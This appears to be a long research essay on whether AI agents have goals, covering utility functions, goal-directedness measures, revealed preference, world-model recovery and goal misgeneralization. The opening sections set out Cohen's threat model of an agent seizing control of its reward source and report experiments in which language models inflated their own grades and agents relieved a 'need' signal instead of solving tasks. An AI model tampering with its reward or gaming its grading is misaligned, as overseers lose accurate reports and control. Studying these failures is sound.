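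- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

A calculation shows how the middle assumptions work together. Suppose the box usually displays 0.6, the agent loses one step's reward by testing, and control of the camera would raise its reward to 1 at every later step. If the agent assigns the proximal hypothesis a probability of 1%, testing raises its expected reward by 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 per later step, so testing is worthwhile if the agent counts rewards from more than 150 later steps. If the probability is one in a billion, it must count rewards from more than 1.5 billion steps.

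Cohen uses both limits to describe agents that would be safe. For a chess program, "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that evaluates games, and the program has no obvious way to test between them with chess moves. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards has too little to gain. Cohen has also proposed sealing an agent in a room with its operator and having it care only about rewards it receives before the door opens, so that it cannot seize control outside and has no reason to try.

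It is harder to teach the agent that the proximal hypothesis is wrong. A designer could cover the camera during training and press a button to mark those rewards as false. The agent's observations would then also fit the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen thinks many such complications might eventually make the proximal hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, but he considers this an open question.

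Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a training process uses reward to select or adjust agents, and that the agents need not want reward. The interviewers who raise this argument with Cohen compare it to breeding from the dogs that perform best at a task, where the dogs never learn about the selection. Cohen replies that an agent placed in one new video game after another has to learn what counts as success while it plays. It must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. He describes an agent that simply wants to win at chess as having an enormous bias towards a single hypothesis about reward.

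The reply works for agents that keep learning their goals from a signal. A policy that receives no such signal after training need not have any hypothesis about reward, and Cohen accepts that narrow tasks may not require one. The disagreement is therefore largely about which kind of agent people will build. Cohen expects the most useful agents to need goals they can learn as they go.

The interviewers also point out that evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet few people try to maximise it. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks. It can also test people only in circumstances that occur, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy in imagined ones. This is a reason to expect trained agents to follow their reward more closely than people follow reproductive fitness, but it does not show how closely.

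### Tampering by trained agents

Africa and Ting prove a simple version of the claim about the reinforcement-learning agent. If a tampering action always gives the maximum reward of 1, and no honest action has an expected reward above some r < 1, then tampering now is better than acting honestly now by at least 1 − r, whatever the discount factor.

They tested this by training two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in another the models still graded themselves but an external measure set the reward. When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Rewarded grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92, but grades that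 had no effect on the reward still exceeded it by about 0.55, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so tampering did not always replace doing the task.

These results support Ring and Orseau's argument that an agent will falsify a reward it controls. They are much weaker evidence for Cohen's argument, because the models did not need to form or test any hypothesis about where the reward came from. The models normally produced a grade as one of their outputs, and training reinforced high grades.

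*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports tampering that Ring and Orseau's reasoning would not predict. Its agents could relieve an internal "need" signal directly, but the total reward for doing so was capped, and solving the task was optimal in every setting the study checked. Agents trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, still relieved their needs and left both tested tasks unsolved, doing worse than agents without the signal. An agent that learns by trial and error may therefore tamper even when its utility function makes honest behaviour optimal, as Hibbard's does, because it may settle on tampering before it discovers anything better. In these experiments, a modest penalty for resetting the signal got the agents to solve the task.

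## Does every behaviour maximise some utility function?

Agents that relieve their "needs" but leave their tasks unsolved score poorly on their designer's utility function. Their behaviour is optimal under another utility function over the same histories, and such a function exists for every deterministic policy. We therefore cannot predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function, unless we restrict which utility functions count.

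### A utility function for any policy

Take any deterministic policy π, and let

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π produces only histories with utility 1, whatever it observes. Its expected utility is therefore 1, the highest any policy can achieve. An agent with any chance of departing from π has a lower expected utility.

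Suppose the robot in the two rooms enters B until it finds coins and then enters A. Four of the 27 possible histories follow this policy throughout: B3A1A1, B0B3A1, B0B0B3 and B0B0B0. The function u gives these a utility of 1 and the other 23 a utility of 0.

| Policy | Expected coins | Expected u |
|---|---|---|
| B until it finds coins, then A | 3.875 | 1 |
| Always B | 4.5 | ¼ |
| Always A | 3 | 0 |

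Always B scores ¼ because it matches the policy only when the first two visits find nothing.

The same construction works for a robot that alternately twitches left and right and ignores everything it observes. The utility function assigns 1 to histories in which the twitches alternate perfectly and 0 to all others.

This argument relies on u scoring the whole history once. Suppose each prescribed twitch instead earned a reward of 1, and the second twitch would break the robot and end a run that would otherwise last 100 steps. The twitching policy would earn 2, while a robot that skipped only the second twitch would earn 99.

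Even behaviour that looks inconsistent can maximise a utility function. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent ends up three pennies poorer and seems to have cyclical preferences, but it may prefer a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, which involves no cycle.

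### Observations alone, and random choices

The construction relies on u being able to depend on the agent's actions. If u can depend only on observations, the result varies with how much they reveal about those actions. In the two rooms nothing changes, because one coin always means A, and three or none always means B. If the robot's twitches don't affect its observations, every policy has the same expected utility, so all policies are optimal, including twitching.

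Between these extremes, some choices can be optimal only if they tie with others. Suppose the robot has one step and knows that room B holds three coins half the time, room C holds three coins a quarter of the time, and room D is always empty. If u depends only on the number of coins found, the expected utility of C is halfway between those of B and D. C can therefore be optimal only if all three rooms tie, which happens when finding three coins is exactly as good as finding none.

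The same limit applies to a policy that chooses at random, even if u can depend on actions. Its expected utility is a weighted average over the deterministic policies it might follow, and an average cannot exceed its largest member, so the random policy is optimal only if all those deterministic policies are optimal. If the robot tosses a coin at each step to choose between A and B, it might follow any of its 8,192 policies, so its behaviour is optimal only if all of them are equally good, as they are under a constant utility function. However, if the history records each toss before the robot acts on it, the robot's policy is deterministic and the original construction works again.

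### Coherence arguments

Coherence arguments are meant to show that capable agents will behave like expected-utility maximisers, because an agent that violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms will accept trades that leave it certainly worse off. Some people have inferred from this that advanced AI will be goal-directed. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) explains that being goal-directed means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

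Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that this inference fails. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument from two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make an agent goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes a similar point about a single run. Whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates the resulting history above all others.

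Shah's argument is sound, apart from the qualification about random policies. To predict the twitching robot's next action from u, we must already know which action the policy prescribes, so u doesn't help us make the prediction.

Grace replies that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Levine describes one such force, which is that competition may, over time, remove agents that trade themselves into poverty. He adds that reinforcement learning scores agents with an explicit objective. A training process that scores final wealth would remove the fruit trader, however consistent its preferences over histories. This is a good reason to expect some agents to be goal-directed, but it depends on facts about training and competition that do not follow from the axioms.

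Bales examines how far the threat of exploitation supports each axiom. He finds arguments from exploitation for completeness, transitivity and independence, although Elliott Thornley disputes the one for completeness in the case of AI. Nobody has found such an argument for continuity. An agent that gives safety absolute priority violates continuity and might pay a penny to remove even the tiniest risk. This is not a certain loss, because the agent gets a lower risk in return.

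Bales also doesn't expect advanced AI to be immune to exploitation. Immunity helps only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the necessary trades. Such a person could often use fraud or threats instead, which work on perfect expected-utility maximisers too. Immunity also takes computation and effort that could improve the agent in other ways. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclical preferences even if every member's own preferences are consistent. He concludes only that exploitation may push AI systems towards approximate expected-utility maximisation, especially where someone is likely to exploit them.

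Exploitation arguments also assume that we know what counts as a loss. The fruit trader has lost three pennies, but whether it is worse off depends on whether it cares about its final holdings or about the trades themselves.

### Three ways to give the claim content

One remedy is to let u depend only on outcomes, such as coins or room temperature. This rules out a strict preference for room C in the example above. But some sensible goals concern actions, such as keeping a promise.

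Another approach is to penalise complicated utility functions. Over ten steps, the robot has 29,524 decision points, so a table of its policy needs 29,524 bits, and for most policies the constructed u needs about as many. By contrast, "maximise the number of coins" is as short for ten steps as for three. But the twitching robot already follows a short rule, "alternate left and right", and restating it as a goal does not make it shorter.

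A third remedy is to require one utility function to explain the agent's behaviour in many environments. On its own this achieves nothing, because the constructed u makes π optimal in every environment. It becomes a real test when u can depend only on outcomes. Suppose a robot always turns left, and that left leads to room B in one building and to room A in another, with signs showing which is which. For a single visit, the first choice requires

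½u(0) + ½u(3) ≥ u(1)

and the second requires the opposite inequality. Both hold only if the robot is exactly indifferent between the rooms.

Levine applies a similar test to a thermostat. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it turns up the cooling as the room gets colder. The description "it keeps the room warm" fits its behaviour well only with the original wiring.

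Bales points out that these tests also need some limit on the agent's beliefs. The robot that always turns left might be trying to maximise its coins while believing that the sign in the second building is wrong.

### What a rational agent's behaviour leaves open

Even if an agent maximises the expected utility of outcomes, its behaviour does not reveal a unique utility function. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because changing the zero or unit of u, or adding reward shaping that cancels over a run, does not affect any choice.

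A constant utility function fits any behaviour, and many others fit a single choice. If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, one visit to B shows only that u(3) is at least 2, so it could be 2.1 or a million. Further choices narrow the range. If the robot is indifferent between one coin for certain and a one-in-three chance of three coins, u(3) must be 3. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a result that observing optimal behaviour across all possible environment dynamics resolves this kind of ambiguity.

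Beliefs are harder to separate from goals. For a fixed number of steps, the value of a policy is

V(π) = Σₕ π(h) × ρ(h) × u(h)

Here π(h) is the product of the policy's action probabilities along the history h, and ρ(h) is the product of the probabilities the agent assigns to the observations. Beliefs and utility appear only as the product ρ(h)u(h), so a change in one can cancel a change in the other, as long as the new beliefs do not rule out any history where the original product is nonzero.

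Three robots could all enter B for different reasons:

| Believed chance that B is full | Utility of 0, 1 and 3 coins | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0, 1, 1.67 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0, −1, −3 | −1 | −0.3 |

The third robot dislikes coins and enters B because it expects to find none. An observer could distinguish the first two by offering a choice between one coin and a fair toss for three coins or none. The first would take the toss, which is worth 1.5 to it, and the second would refuse, because the toss is worth only 0.83 to it. But the observer has to assume that both robots believe the toss is fair. Levine notes that behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world, and the theorems that recover a world model assume a known utility.

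### Goals and errors

Agents also make mistakes. A robot that always enters A may dislike risk, or it may want as many coins as possible and plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann represent an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The pair explains the policy π if p(R) = π.

Every reward function belongs to some planner-reward pair that explains π, because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward. Watching the agent in more situations does not help identify the reward, since the result holds even when the observer knows the whole policy.

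One might hope that the simplest pair is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length K of the shortest program that produces the pair, and point to three degenerate explanations:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward | 0 for every action |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π prescribes, otherwise 0 |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π prescribes, otherwise 0 |

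A short program can build any of these pairs from π. Another short program can compute π from any pair that explains it, by applying p to R. For every pair (p, R) that explains π, therefore,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is small in any reasonable programming language. No explanation can be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

Reversing both parts of a pair also leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity does not favour either explanation. For example, a robot that always enters B could want coins and be good at getting them, or want to avoid coins and be as bad as possible at it.

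Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would accept for human behaviour is more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human errors would have to include such details. The argument applies less to a competent robot, for which "choose the best plan" and "coins" may form a very short pair. In that case, simplicity doesn't rule out the sensible explanation, but it still doesn't single it out.

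Armstrong and Mindermann respond by adding "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants. A common choice is to assume that errors are random and that serious errors are rarer, but then a person who keeps making the same serious mistake appears to want the result. Other researchers start from this assumption and adjust the planner to fit the data. Another suggestion treats apparent errors as the best use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution.

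Measuring an agent's ability separately may also help. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reports that Tom Everitt and colleagues use controlled environments to estimate what an agent can do, then compare its behaviour on a task with the best those abilities allow. This helps to distinguish an agent that cannot do something from one that does not try, but it assumes that the agent was trying in the controlled environments.

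### When a goal predicts better than a rule

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a "device", which maps inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", which optimises some function. They give each description a starting probability of ½ and use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities as the system acts.

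They tested this on an object moving around a grid with four balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons but sometimes takes a wrong step. A device's move depends on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves, which gives 4²⁴ deterministic devices. The calculation averages over all the goals, all the devices, and how reliably the system follows each.

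The table shows how surprising each path was under the two descriptions, this time in natural logarithms, so a lower number means a better prediction:

| Behaviour | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
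| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changes its goal on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

An agent can therefore be inefficient and still be easier to predict from its goal. However, the results depend on which goals and devices are on the list. The object that changes its goal counts as an agent only because the agent description allowed for such changes; if it hadn't, the object's surprise would have been 92.1. "Avoid walls" was not among the four goals, so the wall-follower could not count as an agent with that goal. Random movement counts as a device mainly because the only options were agent and device.

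The method does not depend on how the system works inside. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead. A device description would list a huge number of weights, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win", is short. But if only program length counts, a device description can include a general planner and the goal, so it never needs to be much longer than the agent description. The same flexibility makes simplicity fail as a criterion in Armstrong and Mindermann's work. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the computation time a description needs, which greatly reduces the problem.

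In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead ask how much better a goal predicts an agent's policy than uniformly random choice does. For each level of expected utility the agent could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the observed policy and measure how much better it predicts than uniformly random choice.

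In their example, a mouse can move towards some cheese or away from it. If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 = 0.19

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores ln 2 = 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Neither rescaling nor reversing the utility changes the score, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. If the goal is total coins over three steps, always A and always B both score 3 ln 2 = 2.08, because one is the worst possible policy and the other is the best. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could assign negative scores to policies that do worse than chance.

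In one of their experiments, the score of an optimal policy fell as they enlarged the target area in a small grid, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of a goal. The score stayed high when their algorithm could choose the utility function. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the goal it was optimal for.

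MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can depend freely on the policy's own actions. They avoid this by choosing outcome variables that exclude the actions, but a poor choice of variables can hide a real goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares two methods of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. A method might, for example, draw a random reward function and then a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's score is its probability under the more goal-directed method divided by its probability under the less goal-directed one.

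Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no such measure is objective, because each shows only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so seeking the black hole looks the same as moving at random. A score of zero is reasonable here, since the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal. They also ask how finely to specify a goal, which is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry. Replacing the cheese with other food could distinguish some of these goals, but only once someone has thought of them.

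*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to relying on behaviour at all. If outward behaviour is the only evidence of agency, it becomes the definition of agency, and a system that only imitates an agent will count as one. This objection is strong if agency requires particular internal processes, but weaker against Orseau and colleagues, who claim only that describing a system by its goal can make its behaviour easier to predict. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes internal states into account by checking whether a system's dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs about hidden parts of the world and acting optimally on those beliefs.

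## Behavioural and internal accounts of what an agent wants

An observer can predict a system's behaviour well by attributing a goal to it, even if nothing inside the system corresponds to that goal. On one view, a utility function only summarises what an agent chooses. On another, preferences are states inside the agent that cause its choices, and a utility function can describe them correctly or incorrectly. Economists and philosophers have argued about this since the 1930s, and the same disagreement now affects how researchers study the goals of AI systems.

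### Utility as a summary of choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to replace utility in economics with restrictions on observable choices, because nobody could measure utility. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how this programme ended up producing methods for constructing utility functions. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that suitable restrictions on choices have the same implications for consumer demand as a utility function does, and Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to build a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now fit such functions to observed choices and use them to predict others. If someone picks an apple over a banana and a banana over a carrot, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit both choices and predict that they will pick an apple over a carrot.

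Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, take the behavioural position furthest. In their view, only choices can test an economic theory, and two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. They would attribute the same preferences to all three robots that always enter room B, whether the robot has jammed steering, a table or a planner. They don't mind if psychology inspires an economic model, as Noahpinion (2015) points out, but they object to using psychological findings to test the model or to define welfare, for example as happiness. They argue that no medical examination could measure a person's risk aversion, because only choices reveal it.

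Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, apply a similar idea to large groups of learning programs. A designer has a "world utility" that scores complete histories of the group. Each program may also have a "private utility", stored in its computer, which it tries to increase. But it can be hard to tell which part of a machine represents its goal. Wolpert and Tumer therefore state their theorems in terms of "personal utilities", which the analyst assigns from outside, and call this approach "purely behaviorist".

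One measure of how well a program serves a utility function is the fraction of its possible action sequences that would have done no better, with everything else held fixed. Suppose that room A holds one coin at each of three steps, while room B holds three coins at the first step and none after that. A robot that enters A every time gets three coins. Of the eight possible sequences of rooms, five yield three coins or fewer, so the robot scores 5/8 for maximising coins. Five also yield three coins or more, so it scores 5/8 for avoiding coins. It scores 1 for the goal of getting at least three coins, because it meets that goal.

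A robot that enters B and then A twice gets five coins and scores 1 on Wolpert and Tumer's measure for maximising coins, even if it was guessing. Wolpert and Tumer accept this, calling the distinction between sophistication and luck "specious". They also acknowledge that an incompetent program may score higher for some other utility than for the one it is trying to maximise. Their measure therefore evaluates behaviour without identifying the goal behind it.

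### Preferences as internal causes

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view. Scientists normally accept that the things their best theories refer to exist, even things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. The best economic theories refer to preferences and beliefs, so, they argue, economists should accept that these exist too, unless they have a separate reason to doubt the theories.

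The evidence for a theory can also be narrower than its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. An economist could likewise use only data about choices and still treat those choices as evidence of something in the mind. Dietrich and List hold that a state counts as a preference because of its role in motivating action, and that different physical processes could play that role, so they do not conclude that economics should become brain science.

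The comparison with electrons works best for theories that could have turned out wrong. If a utility function can depend on anything in a history, every deterministic policy maximizes some utility function, so finding one that fits the agent's behaviour is not evidence that the agent contains anything like it. The argument is stronger when a simple function of outcomes keeps predicting the agent's choices in new situations.

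Dietrich and List illustrate the problem with an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but the small apple when offered only the medium and the small. No ranking of the apples by size explains both choices. A utility function over histories can represent them, because the guest's observations include which apples are on the plate. But the guest may be following a rule of politeness or seeking the host's approval, and these choices do not show which.

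Dietrich and List suggest asking the guest, or looking at the guest's choices in other situations. A guest who wants approval might take the largest apple when nobody is watching. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this evidence, since it comes from choices, but not the guest's answer. *How mindless is standard economics really?* replies that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because part of its content cannot be revealed by any general choice procedure.

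### Beliefs and explanations

The philosopher Daniel Hausman regards preferences as comparative evaluations that take into account everything the agent considers relevant. One argument for distinguishing preferences from choices is that choices also depend on beliefs. In an example Beck recounts, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. An observer who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably predict his next choice wrongly.

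Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that economists need only a "limited mentalism" about the options. They can describe Sam's option as eating what he believes is avocado, and include any other perceived feature that would change his choice. This supposedly requires information about his beliefs but not his motives. Beck objects that the features that change a choice are exactly those the agent's preferences respond to, so Thoma's method does use information about motives.

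Defining utility over histories avoids part of this dispute. An observer can describe Sam's policy as eating green paste before he has tasted wasabi and refusing it afterwards, without saying what he believes. However, the policy does not show whether he ate the paste because of a false belief or because he briefly wanted something hot. As with the three robots that entered B for different reasons, the observer has to assume what Sam believes before inferring his utility function.

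Another argument is that if preferring coffee simply means choosing coffee, the preference cannot explain the choice. Vredenburgh (2020) replies in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that we can explain many separate choices by showing that they follow one pattern, even without identifying a cause.

In Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste and tea the next because she wants to be calm for a meeting. A consistent preference that fits both choices would have to be something like "coffee on days without an important meeting, tea on days with one". Thoma doubts that people usually form such detailed attitudes before choosing, and concludes that the preferences in economic models are better understood as patterns in behaviour.

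Beck answers that her preference could be the whole mechanism, including the parts active only before a meeting. An observer who sees her only on days without meetings might conclude that she always prefers coffee. That conclusion fits every choice observed so far, but it misdescribes both the mechanism and her policy. Because it gets her policy wrong, a behaviourist who defines preferences by what she would choose can make the same criticism.

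Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what "behaviour" means. The behavioural account leaves out a great deal if the word means the choices made so far, but less if it means the full policy. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about dispositions to respond to inputs with outputs. That seems right if a preference's only role is to produce choices. It is less convincing if the role also includes relations to other internal states, such as being combined with a separate belief, because two mechanisms with the same policy can differ in those relations.

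### What the behavioural definition makes possible

Thoma sees generality as one advantage of ignoring mechanisms, since the theory then applies however an agent makes its decisions. Beck replies that functionalism is also general, because different mechanisms can play the same role. But a functionalist must still establish that something plays that role, whereas an observer can score a policy without knowing what produces it.

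Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of machine intelligence, published in 2007, uses this freedom to compare very different agents. It scores a policy π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all environments μ in a large class

where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose there are only two environments, with programs of 3 and 5 bits. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.1 in the other scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.116. One that earns 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.103, because the measure gives the simpler environment four times the weight.

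No program can calculate K exactly, so the measure is an ideal rather than a practical test. The environments also supply the rewards, so a capable agent with a goal of its own could ignore those rewards and score badly. The measure therefore shows how well agents achieve goals they are given, but not which goals they have.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

A behavioural definition covers every agent that acts in a certain way, so it also allows proofs about all of them. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that one can recover a causal model of an agent's environment from its decisions if the agent adapts well enough to changes in that environment. Levine explains the idea with the example of a doctor who chooses between two treatments when a hidden variable determines which one works.

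Suppose drug A cures only type 1 patients, with probability a, and drug B cures only type 0 patients, with probability b. The experimenter sets the proportion of type 1 patients to α and tells the agent. Drug A then cures a patient with probability aα, and drug B with probability b(1 − α). If the agent switches from B to A at α = ⅓, the two are equal there, so

a × ⅓ = b × ⅔

and drug A is twice as effective as drug B on the patients it can help. This one switch gives only a ratio. The proof combines many such interventions, including some that hide information from the agent, to find the other probabilities and the causal links.

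The theorem assumes that the observer knows the utility function and that the agent's decision does not alter the variables that determine which decision is best. If the agent is optimal under every intervention, the observer can recover from its policy the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility, apart from exceptional cases such as exact ties. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the error in what the observer recovers grows in proportion to the shortfall.

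*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between sequences.

In this method, an observer offers the agent two incompatible goals and sees which one it pursues. Suppose the robot will visit room B ten times and can aim for either "at most r full visits" or "more than r full visits". Its first action commits it to one of these goals. The better goal is "more than four" when r is 4 and "at most five" when r is 5, and each succeeds with probability 0.62. An observer who sees the robot switch between r = 4 and r = 5 can infer that B is full on between 45% and 55% of visits. With 100 visits, a switch at the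 corresponding point narrows the range to between 49.5% and 50.5%.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, for goals with up to n subgoals. If p is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = ½, this gives the following limits:

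| Maximum number of subgoals | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 5,001 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.032 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent must therefore have an accurate model if it can do this for very long goals. An agent may still know little about rare events, though. With p = 0.001, n = 51 and δ = 0, the limit on the model's error is 0.006, six times the probability.

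Agents that pursue only immediate goals need no such model. If the robot's only task is to find three coins at the next step, entering B is best whether B is full 1% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about its next step.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the average error in the recovered model fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to pursue longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was small and the agents could see its full state.

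The two theorems recover different kinds of knowledge. If two features of the world always change together within a step, an agent can pursue any goal involving them without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know which is the cause only if someone might intervene on one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

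Neither theorem shows how the agent stores this knowledge. The agent could be a huge table that lists an action for every history and every goal. An observer could use the table to calculate how often room B is full, although no entry contains that number and looking up an action involves no prediction. Richens and colleagues therefore claim only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

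Behaviour can also reveal too little, because an agent with a good model may plan so badly that its actions do not show what it knows. Examining the agent's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it runs, could then reveal knowledge that the behavioural method misses. However, the behavioural method works even when the activations are inaccessible, for example because a company keeps them private.

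### A goal and a habit that look the same

Suppose room B is always on the left. One robot stores the goal of maximising coins, calculates that B is worth more than A, and turns left. Another has a habit of turning left. Both robots produce the same distribution of histories over 1,000 runs, so any utility function over histories gives them the same expected value.

The builders then swap the rooms and put up a sign. The first robot reads the sign and turns right, so its expected total over three steps is still 4.5 coins. The second turns left into A and gets 3. Their policies had always differed, but none of the 1,000 runs included the sign. The behavioural definition can therefore distinguish the robots in principle, but an observer who had seen only those runs could not. An engineer who examined the robots could have predicted the difference.

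Psychologists use a similar test on animals. In experiments that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then paired that food with illness, away from the lever, and tested the rats without giving them any food. The rats pressed less, which suggests they had been acting on the value of the food. Adams later found that after much longer training, rats could keep pressing as before, as if from habit.

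Suppose a third robot has a better table, with an entry for every position of the rooms and every sign, and always acts as the planner would. No ordinary test of its behaviour could distinguish it from the planner, but an engineer would have to change the two robots' goals in different ways. To make the planner aim for at least three coins, the engineer changes its stored goal. To make the third robot do the same in a fixed arrangement of the rooms, the engineer must change three of the 13 entries in its table, those for the start, one visit to A and two visits to A. Every other arrangement needs its own changes.

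An observer could treat the engineer's changes as part of the environment and ask how each robot would behave after them, which would make the difference behavioural again. But this works only by including the agent's internals in the history, as with visit counts and blood sugar.

### Reward and the goals that training produces

Trained AI systems can fail in the same way as the robot that always turns left. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player passes obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. It had kept its skills but was pursuing something other than the coin.

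The training reward was consistent with both "get the coin" and "reach the end", so the agent did not have to distinguish them during training. The test ruled out the coin as the agent's goal in those levels, but it did not show whether the agent represented the end of the level as a goal or had only learned to move right.

Looking inside a network can provide some of the missing evidence. Mini, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They found eleven channels in its network that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly control where the agent went by altering these channels. The agent also had other goals that depended on the situation, so even this fairly simple network did not contain a single stored utility function.

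A simple calculation illustrates Alex Turner's argument that training can use reward to adjust an agent without making the agent want it. Suppose a robot chooses B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only adjustable number and starts at 0, so that p = ½. If the robot enters B and finds three coins, a simple training rule with a learning rate of 0.1 raises θ by

0.1 × 3 × (1 − ½) = 0.15

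and p rises to 0.54. A visit to A brings one coin and lowers θ by 0.05. On average, the increases are larger, so training gradually makes the robot prefer B. The robot never represents the reward or predicts it. If the designer switches off the reward and stops training, the robot continues to enter B just as often.

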